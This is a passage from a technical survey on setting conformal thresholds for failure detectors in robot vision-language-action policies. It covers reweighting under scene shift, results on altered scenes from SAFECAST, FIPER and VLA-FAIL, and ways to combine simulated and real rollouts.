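|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.8 | 61 | 1.8% |
| 25 | 3.6 | 31 | 3.5% |
| 10 | 9 | 12 | 8.3% |
| 5 | 18 | 6 | 15.3% |
| 1 | 90 | 1.2 | 47.4% |

Reweighting therefore works best when the calibration data already include plenty of rollouts from the scenes that will become common. It is also more useful when conditions vary continuously, as brightness and object position do, because the rollouts then don't fall into obvious groups that could be calibrated separately.

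The correction can also lower the threshold. Angelopoulos and Bates note that this happens when easier cases become more common. Without the correction, a robot that moves to easier scenes would keep too high a threshold and miss failures it could have caught.

Like the ordinary guarantee, the weighted one holds on average over possible calibration sets, and large weights make individual sets less reliable. *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (Pournaderi and Xiang, 2024) bounds how far the error rate for one calibration set can exceed its target. The main term in the bound is proportional to the largest weight divided by the square root of the number of calibration points. If the largest weight is 9, getting the same bound as with equal weights can take up to 81 times as much data.

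### Estimating the weights with a classifier

Developers rarely know exactly how often each scene will occur, so they usually train a classifier to distinguish deployment scenes from calibration scenes. If the classifier gives a scene probability p of coming from deployment, the scene's estimated weight is p/(1 − p). This may differ by a constant factor from the true ratio of the scene's frequency in deployment to its frequency in calibration, but the factor cancels when we divide by the sum of the weights.

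The classifier needs only initial scenes from deployment, not rollouts or labels. A developer could photograph a new kitchen at different times of day and get a threshold before the robot has attempted anything there.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested classifier weights on NASA measurements of wing-section noise, with five input variables and an artificial shift in two of them. Against a target error rate of 10%, the average was 17.8% without weights, 9.2% with the true weights and 9.0% with weights estimated by the classifier.

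For a failure detector, the classifier has to compare the scenes from all calibration rollouts, failed ones included, with all the scenes from deployment. Because the threshold is calibrated only on successes, a developer might leave out the scenes of failed calibration rollouts, which would give too much weight to hard scenes. If the policy succeeds in 80% of rollouts in bright light and 40% in dim light, dim scenes would get twice the relative weight they should. Including the scenes of failed rollouts fixes this, as long as the chance of success in each scene is the same in deployment as in calibration.

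Lou and Luo (2026), in *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction*, calculate what errors in the weights cost. They use a version of the method that may raise the threshold further to allow for sampling error. At a chosen confidence level, and for a failure detector, their bound is:

false-alarm rate ≤ α + Δ_w × Δ_s + Δ_shift + η

- Δ_w is the average absolute error of the weights over calibration scenes.
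- Δ_s measures how much the score depends on the scene. It is half the largest difference, between any two scenes, in the chance that a success crosses the same threshold.
- Δ_shift measures how much the relation between scene and score has changed since calibration.
- η is the sampling error, which shrinks as the effective sample size grows.

Suppose the developer in the dim-light example believes 80% of successes in deployment will be in dim light, but the true share is 90%. The estimated weights are then 8 and 2/9 instead of 9 and 1/9, so Δ_w is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2. At the same threshold, the chance of a false alarm differs by up to 0.5 between dim and bright light, so Δ_s is 0.25. Ignoring sampling error, the bound is 10% + 0.2 × 0.25 = 15%. The actual false-alarm rate would be about 11%.

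Because the bound multiplies the two errors, inaccurate weights do no harm if successes have the same distribution of scores in every scene, though in that case the developer doesn't need weights. The more the score depends on the scene, the more accurate the weights have to be.

The bound requires the developer to train the classifier on data outside the calibration set. The developer could use the initial scenes of the detector's training rollouts, if they come from the same mix of scenes as the calibration rollouts.

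A classifier can also produce wrong weights without the warning of a low effective sample size. Lou and Luo tested their method on photographs of clothing and aimed to keep the error rate from exceeding 10% in more than 5% of trials. The error rate exceeded 10% in 6.5% of trials when the classifier's inputs included measures of the image model's uncertainty, and in 28.0% when the only inputs were the model's raw class probabilities. The classifier that used only class probabilities missed much of the shift and gave weights that were too similar, so the effective sample size stayed near 80% of the full sample.

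### Why images make the weights unstable

A VLA's internal features can consist of thousands of numbers, while a developer may have only a few hundred scenes. With more features than scenes, a linear classifier can almost always separate two sets of scenes perfectly, even if both come from the same distribution. Its probabilities are then close to 0 or 1 whether or not the two sets really differ. Small errors in probabilities near 1 also change the weights a lot, since a probability of 0.99 gives a weight of 99 and 0.999 gives 999.

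Even exact weights can leave too little calibration data, so more data for the classifier would not solve the whole problem. Suppose a scene has d independent, normally distributed features, and each feature's mean shifts by a tenth of the feature's standard deviation. The effective sample size of n calibration successes is about n × e^(−d/100). For 100 successes, that is about 37 with 100 features and 5 with 300. The effective sample size falls this much even though each shift is small and many of the features may not affect the failure score.

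*Likelihood-Ratio Regularized Quantile Regression* (Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) measured the problem on microscope images of cells from 14 laboratory experiments. The researchers calibrated on 13 experiments and tested on the one left out, repeating this for each experiment. They aimed for 90% of the label sets to contain the correct label. Without weights, the share missed this target by 5.36 percentage points on average. Weights from a classifier trained on an image model's features reduced the average miss only to 4.03 points.

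Their own method reduced it to 1.56 points by learning a threshold that varies with the image, without estimating the weights first. During training, a penalty pulls the threshold function towards a multiple of the true weights. The penalty can be computed without knowing those weights because the average squared difference between any function h and the true weights equals, up to a constant, the average of h² over old scenes minus twice the average of h over new ones, and both averages can be estimated from unlabelled images. But a robot developer may find this hard to copy, since 60 to 90 calibration successes are not much data for learning how a threshold should vary with the scene.

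Another approach, *KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026), caps the weights and chooses them to make the old data match the new data as closely as possible in feature space. A selective version also leaves out new cases that have no similar calibration data. In tests on predicting molecular properties, *KMM-CP* reduced the gap between actual and target coverage by more than half compared with existing methods. A robot using the selective version could report that it has no reliable threshold for the current scene, which is safer than using a detector that never raises an alarm.

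When the developer knows what has changed, the simplest remedy is to compute the weights without images. Tibshirani and colleagues show that if one low-dimensional variable causes the whole shift, the weights need to depend only on that variable. For example, if a robot's workplace has become darker but is otherwise the same, the developer can compute the weights from light-meter readings. This fails if the objects in the workplace have also changed.

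### New objects, instructions and skills

If an object never appeared in calibration, the ratio for scenes that contain it has a zero in the denominator. No weighting of the old rollouts can represent those scenes.

If the classifier easily distinguishes new scenes from old ones, the old rollouts get almost no weight. Suppose the developer limits the classifier's probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99, as Tibshirani and colleagues did with one of their classifiers to avoid infinite weights. If all 100 calibration successes are at the lower limit and the new rollout is at the upper one, the new rollout carries 99% of the total weight, and the threshold is infinite for any realistic target.

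If the classifier cannot easily distinguish the new scenes from the old ones, the weights are moderate and the threshold is finite. The threshold may work well if the detector also responds to the new object as it would to a familiar one, but the guarantee no longer applies.

A new instruction can cause a less visible failure. Suppose tasks A, B and C from the earlier example start with the same objects on the same table, and the classifier receives only the images. It cannot distinguish task C's scenes from the calibration scenes, so the weights are all about 1 and the threshold stays at 1.3. That threshold flags 70% of successful rollouts on C, because the new task changes the relation between scene and score.

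In Lou and Luo's bound, this change is Δ_shift, which they say no one can estimate from unlabelled deployment data. Every statistic the developer computes from the images may look normal. Treating the instruction as part of the scene would expose the difference, but then no calibration rollout would match task C, so the threshold would be infinite.

Reweighting therefore couldn't have restored VLA-TuG's guarantee on the unseen LIBERO-X tasks. It can help when the mix of seen tasks changes. Suppose a developer calibrates on equal numbers of successes from tasks A and B, and B later makes up 90% of successes. The pooled threshold of 1.3 would then cause false alarms in 18% of successes instead of 10%. Weights of 0.2 for A and 1.8 for B would correct this, and the developer could get them from a log of completed tasks without a classifier. Separate thresholds for A and B would also work, so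 weights are most useful when each task has too few successes for its own threshold.

### Uses in robotics

No published robot failure detector appears to use weighted conformal prediction. The closest experiment on a real robot is in *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (Mittal and Gupta, 2026), which calibrates the errors of a world model, a network that predicts what the camera will record after an action. The experiment uses 192 single-step transitions from 15 episodes in which a Franka arm picked, pushed or folded objects. Each transition's score is the difference between the predicted and actual image features.

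Mittal and Gupta created a shift by resampling these transitions so that small movements were common in calibration and large ones in testing. The world model made larger errors on larger movements. They drew 500 transitions for calibration and 10,000 for testing, and repeated this 50 times. The table shows how often the prediction error exceeded the threshold under the strongest shift. The target rate was 10%.

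| Calibration | Errors above the threshold | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | 45.0% | 500 |
| Weights from a classifier | 9.1% | 73 |
| Weights from a classifier, capped at 5 | 16.2% | 125 |

The true weights gave 9.0%, almost the same as the estimated ones. Capping the weights increased the effective sample size but brought back part of the error, because the largest true weight was about 20.

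This shows that the method can work on data from a physical robot, but under very favourable conditions. The classifier received only the variable that defined the shift, the classifier's mathematical form matched the shift exactly, and every test transition could occur in calibration. The guarantee covers single steps, and Mittal and Gupta say that whole trajectories would need additional data or methods. A failure detector would have to weight whole rollouts by their initial scenes, usually without knowing which features had changed.

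Related work comes close in other ways. *Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) treats a whole episode as the outcome of its initial state, but its weights correct for a change of policy, and it predicts a policy's value instead of detecting failures. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) applies weighted conformal prediction to labelled trajectories.

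Research on robot safety more often uses corrections other than reweighting. *SAFECAST* calibrates on deliberately altered scenes. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) compares ordinary, adaptive and robust conformal prediction for predicting collisions, but does not include weighted conformal prediction. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) offers a likely reason why weighting is neglected: the necessary ratios are hard to evaluate in high-dimensional spaces.

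Robust conformal prediction avoids estimating the ratios. The user assumes a limit on how far deployment can differ from calibration, and the method raises the threshold enough to cover the worst case within that limit. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) uses it to predict whether a system will violate its safety requirements. Unlike reweighting, robust conformal prediction allows the relation between scene and score to change. But the user has to know the limit in advance, and a large limit makes the detector useless. For example, a limit of 0.1 in total variation distance uses up a 10% false-alarm target, so the threshold becomes infinite and the detector never raises an alarm.

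## How do detectors hold up in changed scenes?

Thresholds set in ordinary scenes can cause many more false alarms than intended when the scene or the wording of the request changes, even if the task stays broadly the same. For example, the light may be dimmer, an extra object may lie on the table, or the cup may start further away. On LIBERO-Plus, the altered version of LIBERO, SAFE flagged about 27% of π0's successful rollouts at a target false-alarm rate of 10%. Adding rollouts from altered scenes to SAFE's training and calibration data cut this to about 13%.

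### Unfamiliar scenes in which the policy copes

A detector that scores only unfamiliarity also raises false alarms when the policy succeeds in an unfamiliar scene, as happened with Agia's resized boxes. A developer can raise the threshold until these alarms stop, but the detector then misses every failure that scores no higher than those successes.

Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, measured how closely unfamiliarity and harm go together. They worked with SmolVLA, a small VLA, on LIBERO-10. Their score compares the VLA's current internal features, z, with stored features from its training demonstrations:

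u(z) = 1 − k(z)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ k(z)

Here k(z) lists the similarity of z to each stored observation on a scale from 0 to 1, K holds the similarities among the stored observations, and λ is a small constant. The score is close to 1 when no stored observation resembles z and close to 0 when one does. The formula does not use any information about whether rollouts succeeded.

They then altered the start of each task in 17 ways and tested how well the score separated altered starts from ordinary ones. The table gives some results for their best version, which takes features from near the VLA's action output. The ROC-AUC here measures how well the score detects altered starts, not failures.

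| Change | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Instruction strongly paraphrased | 1.00 |
| Wrist camera image blacked out | 1.00 |
| One typo in the instruction, not in an object's name | 0.97 |
| Main camera moved by 4 cm and 6° | 0.89 |
| Light reduced to 40% | 0.84 |
| Target object moved by 10 cm | 0.82 |
| Table texture replaced | 0.76 |
| Mild noise on both camera images | 0.59 |

The changes that the score detected best also tended to lower success rates the most, with a rank correlation of about 0.75 to 0.79 for the three scores tested. SmolVLA's success rate fell from 79% in ordinary scenes to 13% with strong paraphrases and to zero without the wrist image. But the relationship was loose. Among the changes that the score detected almost perfectly, some lowered the success rate by less than 20 percentage points and others caused complete failure. Some scene changes that it detected only moderately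 well lowered the success rate by about 40 points. The correlation also depends on which changes the researchers included.

When Keller and colleagues mixed ordinary starts with 12 altered ones, the score predicted failure within a task with a ROC-AUC of 0.79. In a separate experiment with only LIBERO-10's standard starting positions, the ROC-AUC was 0.61. The score is therefore much better at detecting harmful alterations than at predicting which ordinary attempts will fail. Keller and colleagues report no false-alarm rates for whole rollouts, so we can't tell how often such a detector, once calibrated, would interrupt a policy that would have succeeded.

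Separate scores for each input could help an operator interpret an alarm. A version that used only the instruction detected the typo perfectly and correctly did not respond to the dim light. However, when the robot received a familiar instruction for objects that were missing from a familiar scene, none of the single-input scores detected the mismatch, while the version based on the whole policy detected it perfectly.

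### Waiting for a second sign of trouble

FIPER reduces this kind of false alarm because it raises an alarm only when observations are unfamiliar and actions are uncertain. Römer and colleagues calibrated it on successful runs in ordinary scenes, 50 for each of three simulated tasks and 10 for each of two real ones. They altered most of the test scenes by changing block sizes, moving target areas, twisting a rope about its own axis or varying a chair's starting position. Judging by the reported success rates, an average of about three quarters of each task's successful test runs came from altered scenes.

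The next table compares FIPER's rule with one that raises an alarm when either score crosses its threshold. The figures are averages over the five tasks and ten targets from 1% to 10%.

| Alarm when | Threshold | False alarms | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores are too high | Constant | 13% | 59% |
| Both scores are too high | Time-varying band | 16% | 72% |
| Either score is too high | Constant | 57% | 93% |
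| Either score is too high | Time-varying band | 82% | 98% |

Waiting for both signs before raising an alarm prevented most of the false alarms, but the detector also missed many more failures. The false-alarm rate was still two to three times the average target of 5.5%. A different detector, which measures only how far the observations are from clusters of familiar ones, flagged 76% of successful runs as failures.

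Altered scenes may not explain the whole excess. Römer and colleagues trained FIPER's novelty score on the same successes they used to set its threshold. The score is probably lower on those rollouts than on new ones, so the threshold may be too low even for ordinary scenes. In the two real tasks, ten calibration successes are also too few for most of these targets.

FIPER's more sensitive setting, which uses a simpler threshold without a conformal guarantee, scored best on the measure that rewards early detection. It caught 91% of failures but also flagged 35% of successes. All the policies in these tests were trained for a single task, so the results may not apply to VLAs.

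### Adding altered scenes to the data

*SAFECAST* gives the SAFE detector examples of altered scenes. The researchers change the scene or the instruction, run the policy again and record whether it succeeds. They can't edit old recordings instead, because the policy may act differently under the new conditions.

In simulation, they modified LIBERO-Spatial by adding objects that the instruction didn't mention and that didn't block the robot's usual path. They also had ChatGPT write three paraphrases of each instruction and ran each paraphrase three times. On a real Franka arm, the changes included clutter, new objects, different arrangements and reworded instructions, sometimes in combination. For training, they rejected any simulated rollout whose gripper path was nearly the same as that of a rollout they had already accepted.

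The altered rollouts can go into the detector's training data, its calibration data or both. The table gives the number of successes and failures in each set. Only the successes in the calibration sets affect the threshold.

| Policy | Training, ordinary | Training, altered | Calibration, ordinary | Calibration, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulation | 436 / 16 | 72 / 15 | 45 / 5 | 53 / 37 |
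| OpenVLA, simulation | 369 / 81 | 144 / 112 | 42 / 8 | 23 / 94 |
| π0, real robot | 17 / 27 | 6 / 26 | 14 / 28 | 9 / 21 |
| π0-FAST, real robot | 25 / 22 | 13 / 18 | 19 / 19 | 12 / 20 |

A second count in the paper, by type of change, doesn't match these totals. For π0 in simulation, it lists 190 altered training rollouts instead of 87.

### False alarms on LIBERO-Plus

The simulated test used 2,406 LIBERO-Plus rollouts for each policy. π0 succeeded in 64.3% of its rollouts and OpenVLA in 28.8%. *SAFECAST* reports F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are real, but doesn't list false-alarm rates at each target.

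For π0, we can work these rates out. The paper's appendix says that nearly all its detectors for π0 caught every failure at every target. If a detector catches every failure, its false-alarm rate is:

2 × (1 − F1)/F1 × (number of failures)/(number of successes)

At a 10% target, SAFE's F1 was 0.807, so its false-alarm rate was about 2 × 0.193/0.807 × 860/1,546, or 27%. This formula assumes that a detector catches every failure, so it overstates the false-alarm rate if the detector misses some.

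| Target | SAFE | Altered scenes in training | Altered scenes in calibration | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 15% | 15% | 13% |
| 20% | 33% | 22% | 23% | 20% |
| 50% | 47% | 39% | 44% | 41% |

Each addition alone removed most of the excess at the 10% target, and using both helped only slightly more.

SAFE's false-alarm rate was 17 points above a 10% target but slightly below a 50% target. This is probably because most successful runs in the altered scenes received ordinary scores, while a minority scored far above anything in the calibration set. A stricter target does little to prevent false alarms on such outliers, and SAFE's rate was still about 15% at a 2% target. VLA-TuG showed the opposite pattern on unseen tasks, where it met strict targets most closely.

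The extra training data may have helped because it added failures, rather than because the scenes were altered. π0 had only 16 failures in its ordinary training set, and the altered rollouts added 15 more. *SAFECAST* doesn't test whether 15 more failures in ordinary scenes would have helped as much. It also mentions no correction for rollout length, which may help explain how the detectors caught every failure.

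For OpenVLA, adding altered scenes to training raised F1 at the 10% target from 0.88 to 0.92, and adding them to both training and calibration raised it to 0.94. Adding them only to calibration barely changed it. We can't convert these figures to false-alarm rates because the detectors missed some of OpenVLA's failures.

Adding more kinds of alteration didn't necessarily help. The researchers also tried three kinds of lighting, three table surfaces, instructions in the passive voice, and instructions not to put the bowl anywhere except on the plate. Detectors that used all of these together generally had a lower F1 than those that used only extra objects and paraphrases.

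### A constant alarm scores higher on the real robot

The real-robot results look much weaker when compared with a rule that always predicts failure. The table gives F1 averaged over 30 random seeds and targets from 10% to 90%.

| Method | π0 | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict failure | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| SAFE | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Altered scenes in training | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Altered scenes in calibration | 0.45 | 0.75 |
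| Both (SAFECAST) | 0.54 | 0.81 |

With π0, the constant alarm had a higher F1 score than every detector. It would be useless in practice, but F1 does not count successes that a detector correctly leaves unflagged. These scores imply that 58% of π0's test rollouts failed, so a constant alarm catches all of them and is right more than half the time.

Missed failures are still a serious problem, as the low F1 scores show. At a 10% target, SAFE's F1 with π0 was 0.17. Whatever its false-alarm rate, a detector with that score on these data must have caught between about 9% and 16% of failures. With both additions, F1 was 0.30, which means the detector caught between about 18% and 31%. (These ranges treat the average over seeds as a single run.) Altered scenes in training helped π0 more than the full method did, perhaps because the altered calibration rollouts raised a threshold that was already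 too high.

With π0-FAST, SAFECAST did beat the constant alarm, by 0.81 to 0.77. The real-robot tests also include some new tasks, so they don't measure the effect of changed scenes alone. The paper doesn't give the number of test rollouts.

*SAFECAST* also reports a ROC-AUC that can't be compared with the others above. The researchers vary the target from 10% to 90%, plot the detection and false-alarm rates, and take only the area under that part of the curve. A constant alarm gives the same point at every target, so its area is 0, while its ordinary ROC-AUC would be 0.5.

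The measure gives good detectors low scores. With π0 in simulation, SAFE caught every failure at all these targets, so its area equals the width of its range of false-alarm rates. That range was 27% to 59%, which matches the reported area of 0.33. SAFECAST's range was 13% to 58%, which gives its reported 0.45. Over the full range of thresholds, SAFE's area would be at least 0.85 and SAFECAST's at least 0.93, because both still caught every failure at a 2% target, with false-alarm rates of about 15% and 7%.

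Using both additions gave a statistically significant increase in this area in three of the four settings, but not for OpenVLA. These tests compare random seeds, so they show that the gain doesn't depend on a lucky training run, but not that it would recur in different altered scenes.

### What a mixed calibration set can guarantee

If deployment has the same kinds of scene in the same proportions as the calibration set, the usual guarantee applies on average across those scenes. The false-alarm rate can still be above the target in altered scenes and below it in ordinary ones, as with tasks A and B in the earlier example.

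When the proportions of ordinary and altered scenes differ from those in calibration, the guarantee no longer holds, but a weaker limit on false alarms may. π0's simulated calibration set has 45 successes in ordinary scenes and 53 in altered ones. For a target false-alarm rate of 10%, a constant threshold would be the 90th smallest of these 98 peak scores. In the worst case, all eight higher peaks come from altered scenes. By the rank argument, a new success in the same mix of altered scenes would then have at most a 9/54 chance, or about 17%, of causing a false alarm.

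This limit covers only the extra objects and paraphrases in the calibration set, not a moved camera or dimmer light. Reweighting can't help with changes that are missing from the data. *SAFECAST* acknowledges that its method doesn't restore the formal guarantee and that performance may still drop under other kinds of change.

If a robot works mostly in ordinary scenes but more than half the successes in its calibration set come from altered scenes, the threshold may instead be too high, causing the detector to miss failures. The LIBERO-Plus results can't show whether this happens, because they include no ordinary scenes.

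### Calibrating in the same conditions as the test

In *VLA-FAIL*, the calibration set does match the test conditions. Its six real-robot tasks each had ordinary and altered setups. For example, the researchers put differently coloured cubes around a drawer, moved a toy kitchen and replaced a carrot with another object. For each task and policy, they picked 20 successes at random from all the test rollouts, used them for calibration, and tested on the rest. Every rollout ran to the time limit, so a detector could not use its length to tell success from failure.

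At a 5% target for each of its two scores, the combined detector flagged between 0% and 33% of successes, depending on the task and policy. The average was 9.5%, which matches the upper limit calculated earlier for two such thresholds. This excludes π0.5 on the cup-stacking task, because the paper lists the same results for it as for X-VLA, probably by mistake. The 33% came from π0.5 on the drawer task, where about 67 successes remained for testing. That is too many for chance in the test set to explain the rate, though an unlucky calibration set might.

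The policies failed in most of the altered scenes, so most of the successes came from unaltered ones. *VLA-FAIL* doesn't give a separate false-alarm rate for successes in altered scenes.

LIBERO-Plus is a clearer test because both calibration and testing used its altered scenes, with 100 successful rollouts per suite for calibration. The table shows the results for π0.5, averaged over four suites. We calculated the false-alarm rates from the reported balanced accuracy and detection rate.

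| Score | False alarms | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar internal features | 5.1% | 30% |
| Inconsistent action plans | 6.0% | 80% |
| Alarm when either crosses its threshold | 10.2% | 87% |

We leave out the results for X-VLA on LIBERO-Plus because they can't all be right. They show the combined detector catching fewer failures than the unfamiliarity score alone, which is impossible if the combined detector raises an alarm whenever either score does.

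With matching calibration data, both scores had false-alarm rates close to the 5% target, but the unfamiliarity score caught only 30% of failures. Its threshold had to be higher than the scores of nearly all successes in altered scenes, and most failures scored below that threshold. The score for inconsistent plans caught far more failures at almost the same false-alarm rate, probably because π0.5's plans usually stayed consistent when it succeeded in an altered scene.

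## Can simulated rollouts replace scarce real ones?

Simulated rollouts can probably replace many of the real ones that train a failure detector, but we found no experiment that used simulated successes to set the threshold for a real robot. The idea is attractive because simulated rollouts take little effort to collect. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) turns a single video of a real scene into a simulated copy in about five minutes per object. A developer could film a new kitchen and run the policy in the copy hundreds of times before the robot attempts anything in the real one.

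### Why the threshold is the riskier part

Training in simulation only has to teach a detector to score failures above successes. If all its scores are 0.5 higher on the real robot, the ranking stays the same, and calibrating on real successes raises the threshold by the same 0.5. A threshold set on simulated successes would not move, so in the earlier example with normally distributed peaks, the false-alarm rate would rise from 10% to 22%.

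Many things can cause such a shift. Rendered images can change the VLA's internal features, and a simulated object may slip from the gripper more easily than a real one. A running sum also peaks higher on the real robot if successful rollouts take longer there than in simulation.

Simulated and real successes can also look different. In *X2Real* (2026), a policy put a spoon in a bowl in 100% of real rollouts and 80% of simulated ones, but its behavior differed between the two. The real robot moved smoothly and placed the spoon on the first try. A score that responds to hesitation or repeated grasps could therefore differ between simulated and real successes.

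*BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) calibrates when a VLA should decline to act. It describes a similar problem with limits on contact force, calls transferring these limits from simulation to real robots "the central open question", and reports no hardware test.

### A detector trained in simulation

*SAFECAST* includes the most direct test of training on simulated rollouts. The researchers trained a detector on π0's rollouts in LIBERO-Spatial, then set its threshold on real rollouts in altered scenes. They compared it with a detector trained and calibrated only on real data. The table also includes two detectors from the paper's main real-robot experiment. All figures are averages over a range of target false-alarm rates, and the last column is the partial area that *SAFECAST* reports as ROC-AUC.

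| Training data | Calibration data | F1 | Partial area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Real, altered scenes | 0.523 | 0.410 |
| Real | Real | 0.478 | 0.228 |
| Real, ordinary scenes (SAFE) | Real, ordinary scenes | 0.409 | 0.263 |
| Real, ordinary and altered scenes (SAFECAST) | Real, ordinary and altered scenes | 0.541 | 0.381 |

Simulated training beat the real-only comparison on both measures. But the full SAFECAST detector, trained on real data, had a slightly higher F1, so the paper's claim that simulated training outperforms real training depends on which real-trained detector is used for comparison. All four detectors also scored well below the 0.73 that a constant alarm achieved in the main experiment.

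The real sets for π0 were small, with 76 training rollouts and 72 calibration rollouts. Only 9 of the calibration rollouts were successes in altered scenes. The simulated training set had 539 rollouts, but only 31 were failures, compared with 53 in the real training set. If the larger number of rollouts helped, the benefit must have come from the extra successes.

The gain in this comparison has several possible explanations. The real-only detector's results match none of the four detectors in the main experiment, so it is unclear whether its data included altered scenes. If not, the altered calibration rollouts could explain part of the gain. The larger partial area could also come from thresholds that covered a wider range of false-alarm rates, rather than from better ranking. The paper reports no spread across seeds for this comparison and no false-alarm rate at any single target.

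Other evidence also suggests that detectors trained in simulation benefit from some real data. In *I-FailSense*, Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model to judge whether a robot's recorded behaviour matched its instruction. The model reached 90% accuracy on simulated recordings. After the researchers fine-tuned its small classification heads on real data, it reached 74% on real recordings.

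### How closely simulators match robots

Researchers usually check a simulator by comparing simulated success rates with real ones. *PolaRiS* (2025) uses the correlation between the two across policies and a penalty for ranking policies in the wrong order.

Policies' simulated and real-world performance are often very highly correlated. *RoboWorld* (2026), a neural network that generates video of what the robot would see, reached a correlation of 0.989 with a real-world leaderboard across eight policies. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 across six policies for another video model, with GPT-5 judging success from the generated videos. Ranawaka and colleagues used a physics simulator and averaged 0.911 over seven tasks. The correlation can be lower for delicate work. In *X2Real*, it was 0.96 on general tasks but 0.74 once three precision tasks were included.

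A high correlation between simulated and real success rates doesn't mean that the rates are equal, because adding a constant to every simulated rate leaves the correlation unchanged. In *DREAM* (2026), the correlations were 0.98 and 0.99 on two tasks, but simulated success rates were mostly 7 to 14 percentage points below the real ones. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found slightly higher scores in its simulator than in reality. These errors hardly matter when choosing between policies, but the equivalent error in failure scores would shift a detector's threshold.

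Individual simulated and real rollouts may differ even when their averages match. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) paired real trials on a Franka arm with simulated trials that used the same objects and starting positions. They scored each trial from 0 to 1 by how much of the task the robot completed.

| Policy | Real average | Simulated average | Correlation between paired trials |
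|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy, trained on one object | 0.246 | 0.188 | 0.70 |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.825 | 0.820 | 0.59 |
| π0, three easier starting positions | 0.983 | 0.932 | −0.05 |

Across four starting positions, π0's simulated and real averages were almost identical, but the simulator was only moderately good at predicting which trials would go well. With only the three easier positions, it could not predict this at all, partly because nearly every real trial succeeded.

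In tests by Ranawaka and colleagues, *PolaRiS* without any adjustment had a correlation between simulated and real results more than 0.59 below SimFoundry's. Briefly fine-tuning the policy on simulated data improves the correlation, but it also changes the internal features that detectors such as SAFE use. Detector scores from the fine-tuned policy may therefore no longer represent those from the policy on the real robot.

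None of these studies compares failure scores, so they can't tell us whether a simulated threshold would work.

### Limiting the damage from a bad simulator

A developer with a few real successes and many simulated ones doesn't have to choose between them. Bashari, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *General Synthetic-Powered Inference*, combine the two in a way that limits the harm if the synthetic data are wrong. The user picks the usual target α and an extra error ε that would be tolerable in the worst case. For a failure detector with a constant threshold, the method becomes:

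1. Apply the rank rule to the real peaks with target α. This gives the upper limit.
2. Apply it to the real peaks again with the looser target α + ε. This gives the lower limit.
3. Pool the real and simulated peaks and apply the rule with target α.
4. Use the pooled threshold if it lies between the two limits. Otherwise, use the limit closest to it.

The final threshold always stays between the lower and upper limits. The lower limit keeps the false-alarm rate to at most α + ε, however bad the simulator is, and the upper limit ensures that the detector catches at least as many failures as it would with real data alone. As with ordinary calibration, the real successes must be exchangeable with those in deployment.

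Suppose a developer has 19 real successful rollouts and 981 simulated ones, and sets α and ε to 5%. The upper limit is the highest real peak, say 0.95, and the lower limit is the second highest, say 0.80. The pooled threshold is the 951st smallest of the 1,000 peaks.

| Simulated scores | Pooled threshold | Final threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to real ones | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Much too low | 0.60 | 0.80 |
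| Much too high | 1.30 | 0.95 |

We can calculate how much this helps in the earlier example with normally distributed peaks by assuming a perfect simulator and unlimited simulated data. The table also includes a second version of the method without the upper limit.

| Method | Average false-alarm rate | Detection rate in the middle 80% of calibration sets | False-alarm limit with any simulator |
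|---|---|---|---|
| 19 real successes only | 5.0% | 29% to 79% | 5% |
| Both limits | 6.3% | 54% to 79% | 10% |
| Lower limit only | 4.5% | 54% to 64% | 10% |

With both limits, simulated data can only lower the threshold. This prevents one unusually high real peak from making the detector miss most failures, but it can't correct a threshold that is too low. As a result, the average false-alarm rate rises slightly above 5% even with a perfect simulator. Dropping the upper limit fixes this and gives the most stable results, but simulated scores that are much too high could then raise the threshold until the detector catches nothing.

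The method still needs real successes. Without any, both limits and the final threshold are infinite. With α and ε both 5%, the lower limit is finite only with at least nine real successes, the same number an ordinary 10% target requires. A good simulator can bring the false-alarm rate closer to 5%, but the guarantee is no better than 10%.

An earlier method, *Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* (Bashari, Maor Lotan and colleagues, 2025), maps real scores onto synthetic ones. For each rank among the real scores, it calculates a window of synthetic scores where a score of that rank would probably fall if the two distributions were the same. It then moves each real score to a nearby synthetic score inside its window and applies the threshold from the synthetic data. This is equivalent to taking a synthetic threshold and keeping it between two of the ranked real scores.

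We calculate that with 15 real successes, 1,000 simulated ones, a 5% target and the paper's window size, the lower limit is the highest real peak. The false-alarm rate is therefore at most 1/16, or 6.3%, whatever the simulated scores are. The ordinary rule would need 19 real successes to give a finite threshold at this target.

The worst-case guarantee also holds if the developer uses the same real successes to adjust the simulated scores. For example, the developer could rescale and shift the simulated scores to match the real ones, or keep a fixed number of simulated rollouts that resemble the real ones. Such adjustments could remove a simple offset caused by rendering or timing.

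Applying either method to robots is still a proposal by analogy, since the experiments covered tasks such as classifying images, predicting medical spending and detecting outliers in tables of data. Bashari and colleagues calibrated an image classifier on realistic-looking generated pictures of Siberian huskies. The label sets should have included the correct label 95% of the time, but did so only about 60% of the time. A failure detector calibrated in a convincing simulated kitchen could fall short of its target in the same way.

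### Correcting a simulated false-alarm rate

Prediction-powered inference estimates an average from many cheap predictions and a few real measurements. Badithela and colleagues use it to estimate a policy's real performance:

estimate = average of all simulated results + average of (real − simulated) over the paired trials

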